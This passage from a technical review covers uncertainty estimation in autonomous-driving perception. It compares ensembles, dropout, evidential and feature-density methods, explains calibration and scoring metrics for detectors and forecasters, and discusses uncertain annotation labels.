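| Ensemble, merged before duplicate removal | 29.23 | 33.21 | 0.71 | 15.24 | 6.06 | 2.3 |
| Ensemble, merged after duplicate removal | 29.18 | 32.47 | 0.69 | 15.23 | 3.35 | 4.1 |
| Dropout, no variance head | 28.10 | 18.22 | 0.69 | 2,806.52 | 2.45 | 5.7 |

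The ensembles detected objects slightly more accurately than a single network with a variance head, but their box likelihood was almost the same. Dropout lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and made the class probabilities slightly worse. Bayesian fusion of duplicate boxes improved the box likelihood far more than ensembling did and ran faster.

Dropout without a variance head did worst on boxes. Its only measure of box uncertainty was the spread between passes. This measure failed for the same reasons as the spread among duplicate boxes, so it was not a substitute for the noise term.

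To test distribution shift, they ran the same detectors on 7,481 frames from KITTI and 5,000 from a dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They scored only cars and people, the two classes that all three datasets define in the same way. Mean average precision, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Method | BDD | KITTI | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 40.63 | 37.11 | 5.33 |
| Variance head | 41.09 | 39.15 | 5.96 |
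| Variance head, Bayesian fusion | 41.33 | 39.32 | 6.01 |
| Variance head, dropout | 40.39 | 38.90 | 5.97 |
| Ensemble, merged before duplicate removal | 41.85 | 39.50 | 5.95 |

No method prevented the collapse on Lyft. Calibration can also worsen greatly when accuracy falls only a little, as happened on KITTI. There, the detectors gave correct detections higher probabilities than on BDD, but their calibration error rose to about the same level as on Lyft.

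The box measures barely changed under shift for detectors with a variance head. The two methods without one had box calibration close to the best on BDD but the worst on Lyft. Ensembles were not substantially better than a single network on any dataset, and dropout made results worse. Feng and colleagues concluded that the benefit of sampling did not justify the computation it required.

### How far that conclusion holds

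The likelihood scores cover only detections that overlap a true object by more than 0.7. On Lyft, where mean average precision was about 6%, the scores leave out the missed objects and badly placed boxes that account for much of the failure. Disagreement between networks should be most useful in those cases. Feng and colleagues suggest that this selection is why the box measures changed so little. However, their test of distinguishing true detections from false ones includes false detections, and ensembles did no better there.

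Feng and colleagues attribute the small gain from ensembles to the size of the training set, since 70,000 frames may leave little epistemic uncertainty. This explanation is plausible for BDD but less convincing for Lyft, because those frames clearly did not prepare the detector for Lyft's images. They also limit their conclusions to their own setup, a single-stage detector on two-dimensional camera images.

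Later results are mixed. Beemelmanns and colleagues found both sampling methods mainly overconfident on nuScenes, while Yang and colleagues found a clearer benefit with a DETR-type detector on Cityscapes, a set of street images. They also tested a version of Cityscapes with simulated fog and 150 metres of visibility. Yang and colleagues measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence scores and the share of detections that are correct.

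| Method | Calibration error, clear (%) | Calibration error, fog (%) | Decoder time (ms) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 11.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 | 43.2 |
| Dropout, five passes | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 43.2 |
| Ensemble, five members | 9.8 | 12.1 | 53.4 | 89.3 |
| Query groups | 10.4 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 43.5 |
| Query groups with dropout | 10.4 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 43.5 |

The ensemble cut the error by 2.0 percentage points in clear images and by 5.0 in fog, so it helped more when the images were unfamiliar. The rule for combining scores also mattered. If only three of five detection sets contain an object, Yang and colleagues multiply its highest score by 3/5, so 0.9 becomes 0.54. Without this scaling, their query groups had a calibration error of 13.4% in clear images, worse than the plain detector's.

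The evidence for ensembles is weaker for boxes than for confidence scores under shift. All the sampling methods roughly doubled the plain detector's PDQ, but the plain detector has no box distribution, and the comparison does not include a variance head. It therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding that a variance head provides most of the benefit for boxes.

Sampling can also be much faster than it was in 2020. Yang and colleagues ran the five dropout passes in parallel in the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into detections, and this took 1.7 times as long as a single pass. However, the timings exclude the image encoder, which all the methods shared, including the ensemble. Five complete networks would need more computation than the table suggests, but their disagreement might also be more informative, because if a shared encoder misses the pedestrian in the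 fog, all five sets of detections probably will too.

### Ensembles inside one network

The query groups in the table are one of several ways to fit multiple ensemble members into one network. Yang and colleagues build on Group DETR, a method that trains five groups of object queries and normally discards four of them after training. They keep all five and block the exchange of information between groups. Each group then returns its own set of detections in the same pass.

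MIMO (multi-input multi-output) gives one network several image inputs and the same number of outputs. During training, the inputs receive different images, and each output is trained to match the labels of its own image. In deployment, every input receives the same image, so the network produces several separately trained predictions for it. Packed-Ensembles divide the channels in each layer into groups that do not exchange information, so one network contains several smaller ones that a graphics processor can run together.

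Both designs use less time and memory than separate full-size networks, but MIMO's members share most of their weights, and the members of a packed ensemble usually have less capacity than a full network.

### Evidential networks

Evidential methods dispense with multiple answers. The network predicts a distribution over its own output probabilities in a single pass. For classes, this is a Dirichlet distribution. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a common version in which the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of K classes:

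α_k = e_k + 1,  S = Σ α_k,  p_k = α_k / S,  vacuity = K / S

Vacuity measures the lack of evidence. If the classes are "pedestrian" and "cyclist" and there is no evidence for either, both probabilities are 0.5 and the vacuity is 1. With evidence of 49 for each, the probabilities are still 0.5, but the vacuity is 0.02. The first result should mean that the object is unfamiliar, and the second that it is familiar but ambiguous.

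For box parameters, the usual choice is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The network outputs a position γ and three other parameters, ν, α and β. The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is that value divided by ν. With α = 3, β = 0.6 and ν = 1.2, the variances are 0.30 and 0.25, the same split as in the three-member ensemble above. Some forecasting models also use evidential outputs.

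### Why labels do not determine the evidence

The main criticism concerns training, where each example has one label, such as "pedestrian", but none for how certain the network should be about its own probability. Hölle and colleagues train with the loss log S − log α_c, where c is the correct class, plus a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Without the penalty, the loss depends only on the ratio α_c/S.

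If a network can't distinguish between the images in a group where 90% show pedestrians and 10% show cyclists, α = (9, 1) and α = (90, 10) both give the correct pedestrian probability of 0.9 and the same average loss. But the vacuity is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The penalty makes the losses differ, but developers choose its weight, and that choice helps determine how uncertain the network appears.

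The normal-inverse-gamma version has the same problem. For a fixed γ and α, the likelihood of any observed position depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. These three settings, all with α = 3, therefore fit every possible label equally well:

| β | ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

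The total variance is 0.55 in every row, so the data can teach the network the total but not the split.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the losses proposed for such networks do not reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) generalises this result. For ordinary probabilities, there are losses that only the true probability minimises, but there seems to be no counterpart for distributions over probabilities. The paper concludes that learning such distributions requires a Bayesian prior.

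*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to classification, regression and counts. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reviews its theorems. One theorem covers a different loss, which averages the error over draws from the predicted distribution. Without a penalty, the best distribution under that loss is a single spike, so the network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero.

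The replies are mostly practical. Jürgens and colleagues describe evidential uncertainty as relative rather than absolute, but a relative measure can still rank inputs from familiar to strange. Hölle and colleagues trained an evidential classifier to separate known from unknown objects in street scenes. Its false positive rate averaged 2.5% across five benchmarks, and it consistently did better than the same kind of classifier trained with an ordinary loss. *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* (Hammam, 2026) reports that a Dirichlet layer reduced overconfident errors in a single-camera system.

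Neither result refutes the proofs. Hölle and colleagues pasted unrelated objects into their training images, so their network had labelled examples of "unknown", which most evidential detectors lack. Hammam added a separate random component to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Evidential outputs can be useful warning scores, but developers should check the epistemic variance against real errors before a vehicle uses it as a distance in metres.

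### Distance from the training data

Another single-pass approach measures how close an input's features are to those of the training set. In *OCCUQ*, Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that uses six cameras to predict which half-metre cubes around the car are occupied, and by what. After training, they collected the features from the network's second-to-last layer and fitted one Gaussian per class to them. On the road, the software calculates the density of the fitted distribution at each new feature vector, and a low density indicates an unfamiliar input.

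This works only if the network keeps different inputs apart. A network could give a fallen mattress almost the same features as a parked car, and the density would then be high. Distance-aware networks try to prevent this by requiring, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂:

C_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ C_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here f gives the features, d is a measure of distance, and C_L and C_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents distinct inputs from being mapped to the same features, and the upper bound prevents small input changes from moving the features far. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, provides the upper bound. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help maintain the lower bound.

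Heidrich and colleagues apply the normalisation only to the final part of the network and assume that the rest meets the lower bound. Their tests of skip connections were also less clear than they suggest. With five layers in the final part, skip connections raised detection of corrupted scenes from 67% to 80%, but with three layers the connections lowered it from 77% to 76%.

Each percentage is the probability that a corrupted scene gets a higher uncertainty than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The corruptions included fog, snow and missing cameras.

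| Method | All cameras affected (%) | Front camera only (%) | Seconds per frame | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 55.4 | 50.2 | 0.42 | 7.1 |
| Dropout, five passes | 63.0 | 51.2 | 2.11 | 7.1 |
| Ensemble, five members | 69.6 | 55.3 | 2.11 | 35.5 |
| Feature density | 80.2 | 57.8 | 0.45 | 7.1 |

Feature density was the best at recognising a corrupted scene and added little time. But when only the front camera was faulty, it was barely better than chance at locating the affected region, which a planner would need to know. The comparison may also understate the ensemble's performance, because Heidrich and colleagues scored it by total entropy, which mixes noise with disagreement between its members.

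The ensemble had the best prediction accuracy. Before recalibration, its average calibration error on corrupted data was 0.040, compared with 0.065 for the plain network. A low density identifies unfamiliar inputs, but it does not improve the prediction.

### Cost on vehicle hardware

Feng and colleagues timed their detectors on a desktop graphics card, and Yang and colleagues used a workstation card. Neither set of timings shows how fast the methods would run on a car's computer, which also has to handle tracking, forecasting and planning. The relative times are more informative. In these tests, a variance head or feature density added between 7% and 47% to the time per frame, while five complete networks took about 3.6 to 6.6 times as long as one.

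*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) also saves computing time. It runs one network per image from a moving camera and compares the depth estimates with those from earlier views of the same place. On indoor video unlike the training data, adding this comparison to a predicted noise variance gave a calibration error 24–28% lower than an ensemble's and used 3% of the energy. The method ran at 30 frames per second on the Arm processor of a miniature robot, using 63 millijoules per small image.

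The method assumes a static scene. On a street, a pedestrian who moves between two views can produce the same disagreement as an error in the depth estimate.

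## Measuring the quality of uncertainty estimates

The choice of metric can change which detector appears to have better uncertainty estimates. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared a camera detector with a LiDAR detector before any recalibration. The camera detector had a lower error than the LiDAR detector on one calibration metric, D-ECE (8.6% against 15.5%), but a higher error on another, LaECE (27.2% against 17.4%). Both metrics compare confidence scores with outcomes, but they define a good outcome differently.

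### Is the probability right?

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts outputs into bins by confidence score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The detector version, D-ECE, uses precision, which is the share of detections that match a real object of the stated class:

D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |s̄_b − precision_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, n is the total number of detections, and s̄_b is the average score in the bin. Suppose a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.9, of which 75 are correct, and another 100 a score of 0.5, of which 45 are correct. The gaps between score and precision are 0.15 and 0.05, and each bin holds half of the detections, so D-ECE is 0.10.

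This detector found 120 real objects. If the test images contain 150 objects, it missed 30, and if they contain 600, it missed 480. D-ECE is 0.10 in both cases because its sum includes only detections. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) therefore recommends metrics that also include the network's background predictions. These metrics can reflect a missed object, although background locations vastly outnumber objects.

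As with average coverage, errors within a bin can also cancel, so underconfidence by day can hide overconfidence at night.

D-ECE ignores how well a box fits once it passes the matching test, which is often an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed localisation-aware ECE, or LaECE. It multiplies the precision by the average IoU of the correct boxes, then averages over the K classes:

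LaECE = (1/K) Σ_c Σ_b (n_cb / n_c) · |s̄_cb − precision_cb · IoU_cb|

If the 200 detections above all belong to one class and the correct boxes have an average IoU of 0.8, the scores should have been 0.60 and 0.36. LaECE is then 0.22.

*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) removes the minimum overlap. Its metric, LaECE0, compares the score with the average IoU of all boxes in the bin, counting 0 for a box that touches no object. In the paper's example, two detected cars have boxes with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The ideal scores are 1 and 0 under D-ECE, 0.74 and 0 under LaECE, and 0.74 and 0.48 under LaECE0. Only the LaECE0 scores indicate that there is a second car. However, a score of 0.5 has zero error under LaECE0 both when every box in the bin has an IoU of 0.5 and when half the boxes fit perfectly and half contain nothing, although a planner would need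 to treat those cases differently.

For box distributions, the coverage gaps that Beemelmanns and colleagues reported are miscalibration areas (MCA). They divide each error by its stated standard deviation, r_i = (y_i − μ_i)/σ_i, and calculate:

MCA = ∫₀¹ |coverage(p) − p| dp

Coverage(p) is the share of boxes with |r_i| ≤ Φ⁻¹(½ + p/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For p = 0.9, the limit is 1.645 standard deviations. If a detector predicts standard deviations half as large as they should be, its 90% intervals contain the true value only 59% of the time, and its miscalibration area is about 0.20, compared with a worst possible value of 0.5.

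Only matched boxes count. In this test, a match requires the predicted centre to lie within 2 metres of the true one, so a pedestrian box that is 2.5 metres off with a stated standard deviation of 10 centimetres does not affect the result. Intervals that are too wide for nearby cars can also offset intervals that are too narrow for distant ones. (Trackers have separate consistency tests for their covariances.)

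### Is the whole distribution good?

Calibration metrics can't detect a lack of sharpness, but scoring rules can. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on what happened. It is proper if predicting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher one.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the class probabilities:

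BS = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_c (p_nc − y_nc)²

The label y_nc is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. To score only whether a detection is correct, a single term (s − y)² is enough. The 200 detections above have a Brier score of 0.23. Correcting their scores to 0.75 and 0.45 would lower it to 0.218. Giving every detection a score of 0.6 would reduce D-ECE to 0 but raise the Brier score to 0.24, because the scores would no longer separate likely objects from doubtful ones.

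This rule is proper because it squares the error. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of detection are real. Under squared error, a calibrated score of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and an overconfident score of 1 has 0.30. Under absolute error, the expected penalty is 0.42 for a score of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a score of 1. LaACE0, a companion metric from Kuzucu and colleagues, has this weakness because it averages the absolute difference between score and IoU.

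Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which the cross-entropy and Gaussian losses compute, is also a proper scoring rule. It applies to both class probabilities and predicted box distributions, and it has no upper limit. If a detector gives a real pedestrian a probability of 0.001, the penalty is 6.9, and at 0.000001 it is 13.8. The squared error is close to 1 in both cases. NLL is therefore good at exposing confident errors, but a few wrong labels can dominate the average.

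The energy score is also proper, but it penalises overconfidence only mildly, as the earlier comparison with the Gaussian loss showed. A model can therefore have a low average energy score and still make some very confident errors.

*Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) notes that NLL does not directly measure calibration error. It can improve because of more accurate predictions or better uncertainty estimates. The NLL of a predicted position also depends on the unit of length. In *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019), Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues compared their constant-velocity forecaster for motorway traffic with a published one. The root-mean-square errors at five seconds were almost equal, at 6.70 and 6.68 metres, but the NLLs were 4.44 and 7.76. They suspect that the earlier work calculated NLL differently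 and say it may have used feet. Changing from metres to feet adds about 2.4 to the NLL of a two-dimensional position, which would explain most of the gap.

Feng and colleagues were surprised to find that none of the earlier papers on probabilistic detectors they reviewed used proper scoring rules. They cite Harakeh and Waslander's finding that three popular alternatives are not proper:

- Mean average precision (mAP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over classes. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by ten changes nothing. Because mAP also ignores box variances, methods in the benchmark by Feng and colleagues could have similar mAP but very different box NLLs.
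- Minimum uncertainty error measures how well a threshold on uncertainty separates correct detections from false ones. It is ½(share of correct detections above the threshold + share of false detections below it), at the best threshold. Multiplying every variance by 100 leaves it unchanged.
- Probability-based detection quality (PDQ) is Σ√(q_class · q_box) / (N_TP + N_FP + N_FN), where the sum covers matched pairs and the denominator counts correct detections, false detections and missed objects. The class term is the probability of the true class. If 70% of such objects are pedestrians and the rest are cyclists, stating 0.7 for "pedestrian" gives an expected √q_class of 0.750, but stating 0.845 gives 0.762. PDQ therefore rewards some exaggeration, although it does penalise missed objects.

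A further metric, Jaccard IoU, compares the predicted box distribution with a distribution for the label.

### Does uncertainty rank the errors?

A runtime monitor needs higher uncertainty for wrong outputs than for right ones, even if the values are not probabilities. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random error has a higher uncertainty u than a random correct output:

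AUROC = P(u_error > u_correct) + ½ P(u_error = u_correct)

For the 200 detections above, with u = 1 − s, AUROC is 0.66. It would still be 0.66 if the detector halved all its scores, so a good AUROC does not mean that a fixed warning threshold will work.

Researchers also use AUROC to test whether uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and the result depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. Oksuz and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday objects. Its AUROC was 99.8% for close-up photographs of house numbers and 83.7% for ordinary scenes that contained none of the training classes. They calculated an image's uncertainty from its three most confident detections, so a street scene with three clearly visible cars could get a low uncertainty even with a mattress in the road. Their test did not include such a case.

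The false-positive rate at 95% recall describes a single operating point. Engineers set the threshold so that the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags:

FPR95 = P(u > t | familiar), with t chosen so that P(u > t | unfamiliar) = 0.95

Some papers reverse the two classes, which changes the FPR95. FPR95 also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. With an FPR95 of 5% and one unfamiliar frame in a thousand, 100,000 frames would produce 95 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones. At ten frames a second, that is one false warning every two seconds on average.

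Risk–coverage curves, also called retention curves, show how much the error falls when the system sets aside its most uncertain outputs. If A_c is the set that remains after keeping the most certain fraction c, the risk is:

R(c) = average error over A_c

"Coverage" here means the fraction of outputs kept, not the share of true values inside an interval. The error rate is 40% for all 200 detections and 25% for the more confident half. A perfect ranking would have reduced the error rate in that half to 0, because 120 detections were correct and the half contains only 100. The curve depends on both ranking and accuracy, so a more accurate detector can have a lower curve even if its uncertainty estimates are useless. The curve also leaves out missed objects and adds no penalty for setting an output aside, although a car that sets aside a pedestrian detection still has to decide how to respond.

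### Scoring several possible futures

A forecast with several modes needs a rule for comparing many paths with the one that actually happened. The usual metrics pick the closest. For modes m, time steps t = 1 to T, predicted positions ŷ and true positions y:

minADE = min_m (1/T) Σ_t ‖ŷ_m,t − y_t‖

minFDE = min_m ‖ŷ_m,T − y_T‖

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p*)²

ADE is the average displacement error, FDE is the final displacement error, and p* is the probability of the mode with the closest endpoint. Benchmarks average each metric over many cases and often add the miss rate, which Mercat and colleagues define as the share of cases in which every mode misses the final position by more than 2 metres.

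Suppose two forecasters predict the same two paths for the pedestrian at the crosswalk, one waiting and one crossing. One forecaster assigns waiting a probability of 0.3, and the other assigns it 0.01. The pedestrian waits. The predicted waiting path is off by 0.2 metres on average and 0.4 metres at the final step, while the crossing path ends 3 metres from the pedestrian's actual position. Both forecasters predict a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction at the final step, which is used to compute the likelihood.

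| Metric | Waiting mode at 0.3 | Waiting mode at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| minADE (m) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| minFDE (m) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Miss at 2 m | No | No |
| brier-minFDE | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| NLL at the final step | 1.98 | 5.38 |

The first three metrics do not use mode probabilities. They also tend to improve when a forecaster adds more paths, since only the best one counts. Brier-minFDE includes the probability of the best path but not the predicted spread around it, and it adds a squared probability to a distance in metres.

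Despite its name, brier-minFDE is not proper when there are more than two modes. If three well-separated modes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reporting those probabilities gives an expected probability penalty of 0.400. Reporting 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03 lowers the penalty to 0.387, so a forecaster scores better by assigning a probability of only 0.03 to a mode that occurs 20% of the time.

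Negative log-likelihood (NLL) evaluates a forecast's modes and spread together. For a mixture of Gaussians, it is −log Σ_m p_m N(y; μ_m, Σ_m). Mercat and colleagues prefer NLL because it covers both, and they consider displacement errors poor indicators for forecasts with several modes. However, a good NLL may come from better paths, better probabilities or better covariances, so engineers still need displacement errors to tell which.

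### How evaluation choices change the ranking

Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) depends on bin width. If 80 of 100 detections with a confidence score of 0.9 are right and 60 of 100 with a score of 0.5 are right, two separate bins give a D-ECE of 0.10, but one wide bin gives 0. Very narrow bins can overstate the error because each holds only a few detections, and chance variation among them looks like miscalibration. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) also sorted detections by box position and size, which requires many more bins. Five bins for the score and five for each of four box properties make 3,125 cells to fill. In that paper, the best recalibration method was usually histogram binning when the test used scores alone, and logistic or beta calibration when it also used box position and size.

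Average calibration error gives every bin equal weight, whereas D-ECE weights each bin by its number of detections. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes the equal weighting as a response to the influence of well-filled bins on ECE. If one bin has 100 detections and a calibration gap of 0.15, and another has 900 detections and a gap of 0.05, D-ECE is 0.06 and average calibration error is 0.10. The abbreviation "ACE" can refer to average calibration error or to adaptive calibration error, which adjusts the bin widths to the data.

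**Score thresholds.** Of the five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared on COCO, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE when they kept detections scoring above 0.3 and the best when they kept those above 0.7. Low-scoring detections can make a detector look better calibrated. When Oksuz and colleagues padded detector outputs with one-pixel boxes that had a score of 0 and matched nothing, LaECE fell and average precision did not change. Adding 800 such boxes to the 200 detections in the example above would cut D-ECE from 0.10 to 0.02. Beemelmanns and colleagues reduce the dependence on one threshold by averaging the error over twelve, from 0.05 to 0.60. This makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but a vehicle runs at only one threshold, where its error may differ from the average.

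Whether a detection counts as correct depends on the matching rule. Seen from above, a pedestrian box 0.6 metres wide that is half a metre off to the side has an IoU of 0.09. It is a false detection under an IoU threshold of 0.5, but a correct one under the nuScenes rule that the centres must be within 2 metres of each other. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the 2-metre rule for D-ECE, but for LaECE they reduce the credit for a match in proportion to its distance from the true centre. A box 1 metre away therefore counts fully in D-ECE and half in LaECE. Errors in estimated depth may explain why the camera detector did so much worse on LaECE.

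Tuning a detector to reduce calibration error under one definition can increase the error under another. When Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted one detector's scores to minimise D-ECE, that error fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

The overall calibration gap depends on how the classes are weighted. Suppose a test set has 950 car detections with a calibration gap of 0.02 and 50 pedestrian detections with a gap of 0.40. Weighting by the number of detections gives 0.039, while averaging the two classes equally gives 0.21. Class averaging is the better choice when the rare class is the vulnerable one, though an estimate from 50 detections is noisy. Object size can matter too. *Beyond Classification* (2023) found that the detectors RetinaNet and FCOS had similar calibration errors on small objects, but that FCOS was better calibrated on medium-sized ones, where both had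 the same average precision.

### Exposing a confident detector that misses objects

If a detector outputs 100 pedestrian boxes, each with a score of 0.99, on images that contain 400 pedestrians, and 99 of the boxes are correct, its precision is 99%, its D-ECE is 0 and its Brier score is about 0.01, but its recall is about 25%.

For a detector that misses pedestrians, the smallest adequate set of metrics is recall and detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), both measured for each class at the score threshold that the vehicle uses. Recall measures the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, and D-ECE measures how well calibrated the scores of the remaining detections are. Both should be reported separately for night, rain and long distances, because an average can hide a group of pedestrians that the detector almost never finds. If the planner also uses box variances, the negative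 log-likelihood (NLL) of the boxes is needed as a third metric.

Kuzucu and colleagues use the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) to measure accuracy:

LRP = (N_FP + N_FN + Σ E_loc) / (N_TP + N_FP + N_FN)

E_loc is the position error of each correct box, on a scale from 0 to 1. LRP penalises missed objects, but its components are easier to interpret than the total. Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors tested, had an LRP of 41.6%. The components show that the detector found 77.3% of the objects and that 89.9% of its detections were correct.

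Mean average precision also falls when a detector misses objects, but it is a poor substitute for recall at the vehicle's threshold. Evaluations commonly calculate it from the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image, including many that a vehicle would discard, such as the earlier pedestrian detection with a score of 0.3.

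## When the labels themselves are uncertain

Calibration metrics and scoring rules treat the label as the truth, but in driving datasets a label is an estimate, and a second annotator may give a different one. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) distinguishes label noise, where the image shows the right answer but the annotator got it wrong, from ambiguity, where annotators disagree because the image doesn't show enough to determine the answer.

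### Why labels are estimates

Class labels depend on definitions. Under a common rule, a person with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, so someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and so is a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot down. Annotators can't apply the rule when a parked car hides the person's feet. A longer labelling guide can cover more cases, but Schwirten and colleagues warn that annotators will eventually forget some of its rules. The guide also has to specify whether a picture of a person, such as one on a poster, counts.

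Box labels involve guesswork because LiDAR reaches only the surfaces that face the sensor. For a car straight ahead, the annotator may have only a few points on the rear bumper and must guess its length from what cars usually look like.

Motion also causes labelling errors, because a LiDAR that takes 0.1 seconds to scan its surroundings records different objects at different moments. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset, with the largest errors on fast objects. These errors affected benchmark scores by more than the usual improvement from one leading method to the next.

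Annotators may also draw boxes only in selected frames and let software interpolate the rest. Suppose the labelled frames are one second apart and the software assumes constant speed between them. If a car is braking at 4 m/s², the box halfway between those frames is off by 4 × 1²/8 = 0.5 metres.

### Six votes out of ten

Suppose ten annotators look at a dim shape beside a crosswalk. Six call it a pedestrian and four don't. A dataset that stores one class per object records "pedestrian" and drops the four dissenting votes. The choice changes the log loss, or cross-entropy:

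| Score for "pedestrian" | Loss against the majority label | Average loss against all ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

For a score s, the last column is −0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.6. If the loss is computed against only the majority label, it keeps falling as s approaches 1, so using a single label favors overconfident scores.

Adding annotators can make this worse. If one person labels each of 1,000 such shapes, about 600 are labeled pedestrians, and a network that can't tell the shapes apart learns a score near 0.6. If ten people label each shape, always split six to four for pedestrian, and the dataset keeps only the majority label, then all 1,000 are labeled pedestrians and the network learns a score near 1. A detector that gave every shape 0.6 would look underconfident by 40 percentage points when tested against these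 majority labels.

The votes measure how annotators read the image, which can differ from the probability that a person is there because annotators can share the same mistake. If later frames showed that 900 of the 1,000 shapes were people, a score of 0.9 would serve a planner better than the vote share.

### Collecting several answers

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, then drew a box around each one. At least 11 people chose a class for each box or answered that they couldn't tell, and ambiguous objects got 11 more answers. The shares of these answers form a soft label, which gives a probability for each class instead of a single class.

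The annotation interface can bias the votes. On Cityscapes, a class received a share of the votes 6.1 percentage points higher when the interface proposed it than when annotators chose freely. A statistical correction reduced the difference only to 5.5 points. There was no such bias on KITTI.

Having few votes also makes soft labels imprecise. With six votes out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all annotators who would say "pedestrian" runs from about 31% to 83%. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier recheck of KITTI's pedestrians that tried splitting the question "Is it a pedestrian?" in two. The first question was whether the object was a real human, which should rule out posters, and the second was what the person was doing, which separates walkers from riders. Multiplying the two shares gives the soft label,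 so 0.9 for "real human" and 0.6 for "walking or standing" give 0.54. The single question, with 11 answers, took 38 seconds of annotators' time per box and left an interval 0.41 wide on average. The full procedure averaged 48 answers and 125 seconds, and narrowed the interval to 0.24.

In preliminary experiments, Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found that training on soft labels improved calibration only slightly. They attribute the small gain to loss functions designed for single labels. Their soft labels also cover only the object's class, not the position of its box.

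### Inferring box uncertainty from LiDAR points

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Spatial Uncertainty in Object Detection*, estimate the uncertainty of a box label without asking more annotators. In the simplest version of their model, each LiDAR point comes from the nearest point on the box's surface, plus Gaussian noise. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over boxes:

p(y | x₁, …, x_K) ∝ p(y) · Π_k N(x_k; v_k(y), σ²I)

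Here y holds the box parameters, x_k is a LiDAR point, and v_k(y) is the matching point on the surface. The prior p(y) represents what we know about the box before we look at the points. The full version lets each LiDAR point match several nearby surface points.

Suppose four points lie on the near end of a car and the noise σ is 0.2 metres. The near end then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√4 = 0.1 metres. No points lie on the far end, so its uncertainty also depends on the prior for the car's length. If that prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the far end has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51 metres.

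In their three-point example, Wang and colleagues give the hidden edges a standard deviation of 0.43 metres, but the covariance matrix they print implies about 0.31. The extended version, *Labels Are Not Perfect* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020), gives 0.30.

The extended version applied the method to about 30,000 cars and vans in KITTI and more than 150,000 vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset. Uncertainty was lowest at the corner nearest the sensor and rose with distance. In nearly 300 simulated scenes, where the true boxes were known, uncertainty also rose as the experimenters added larger errors to the labels.

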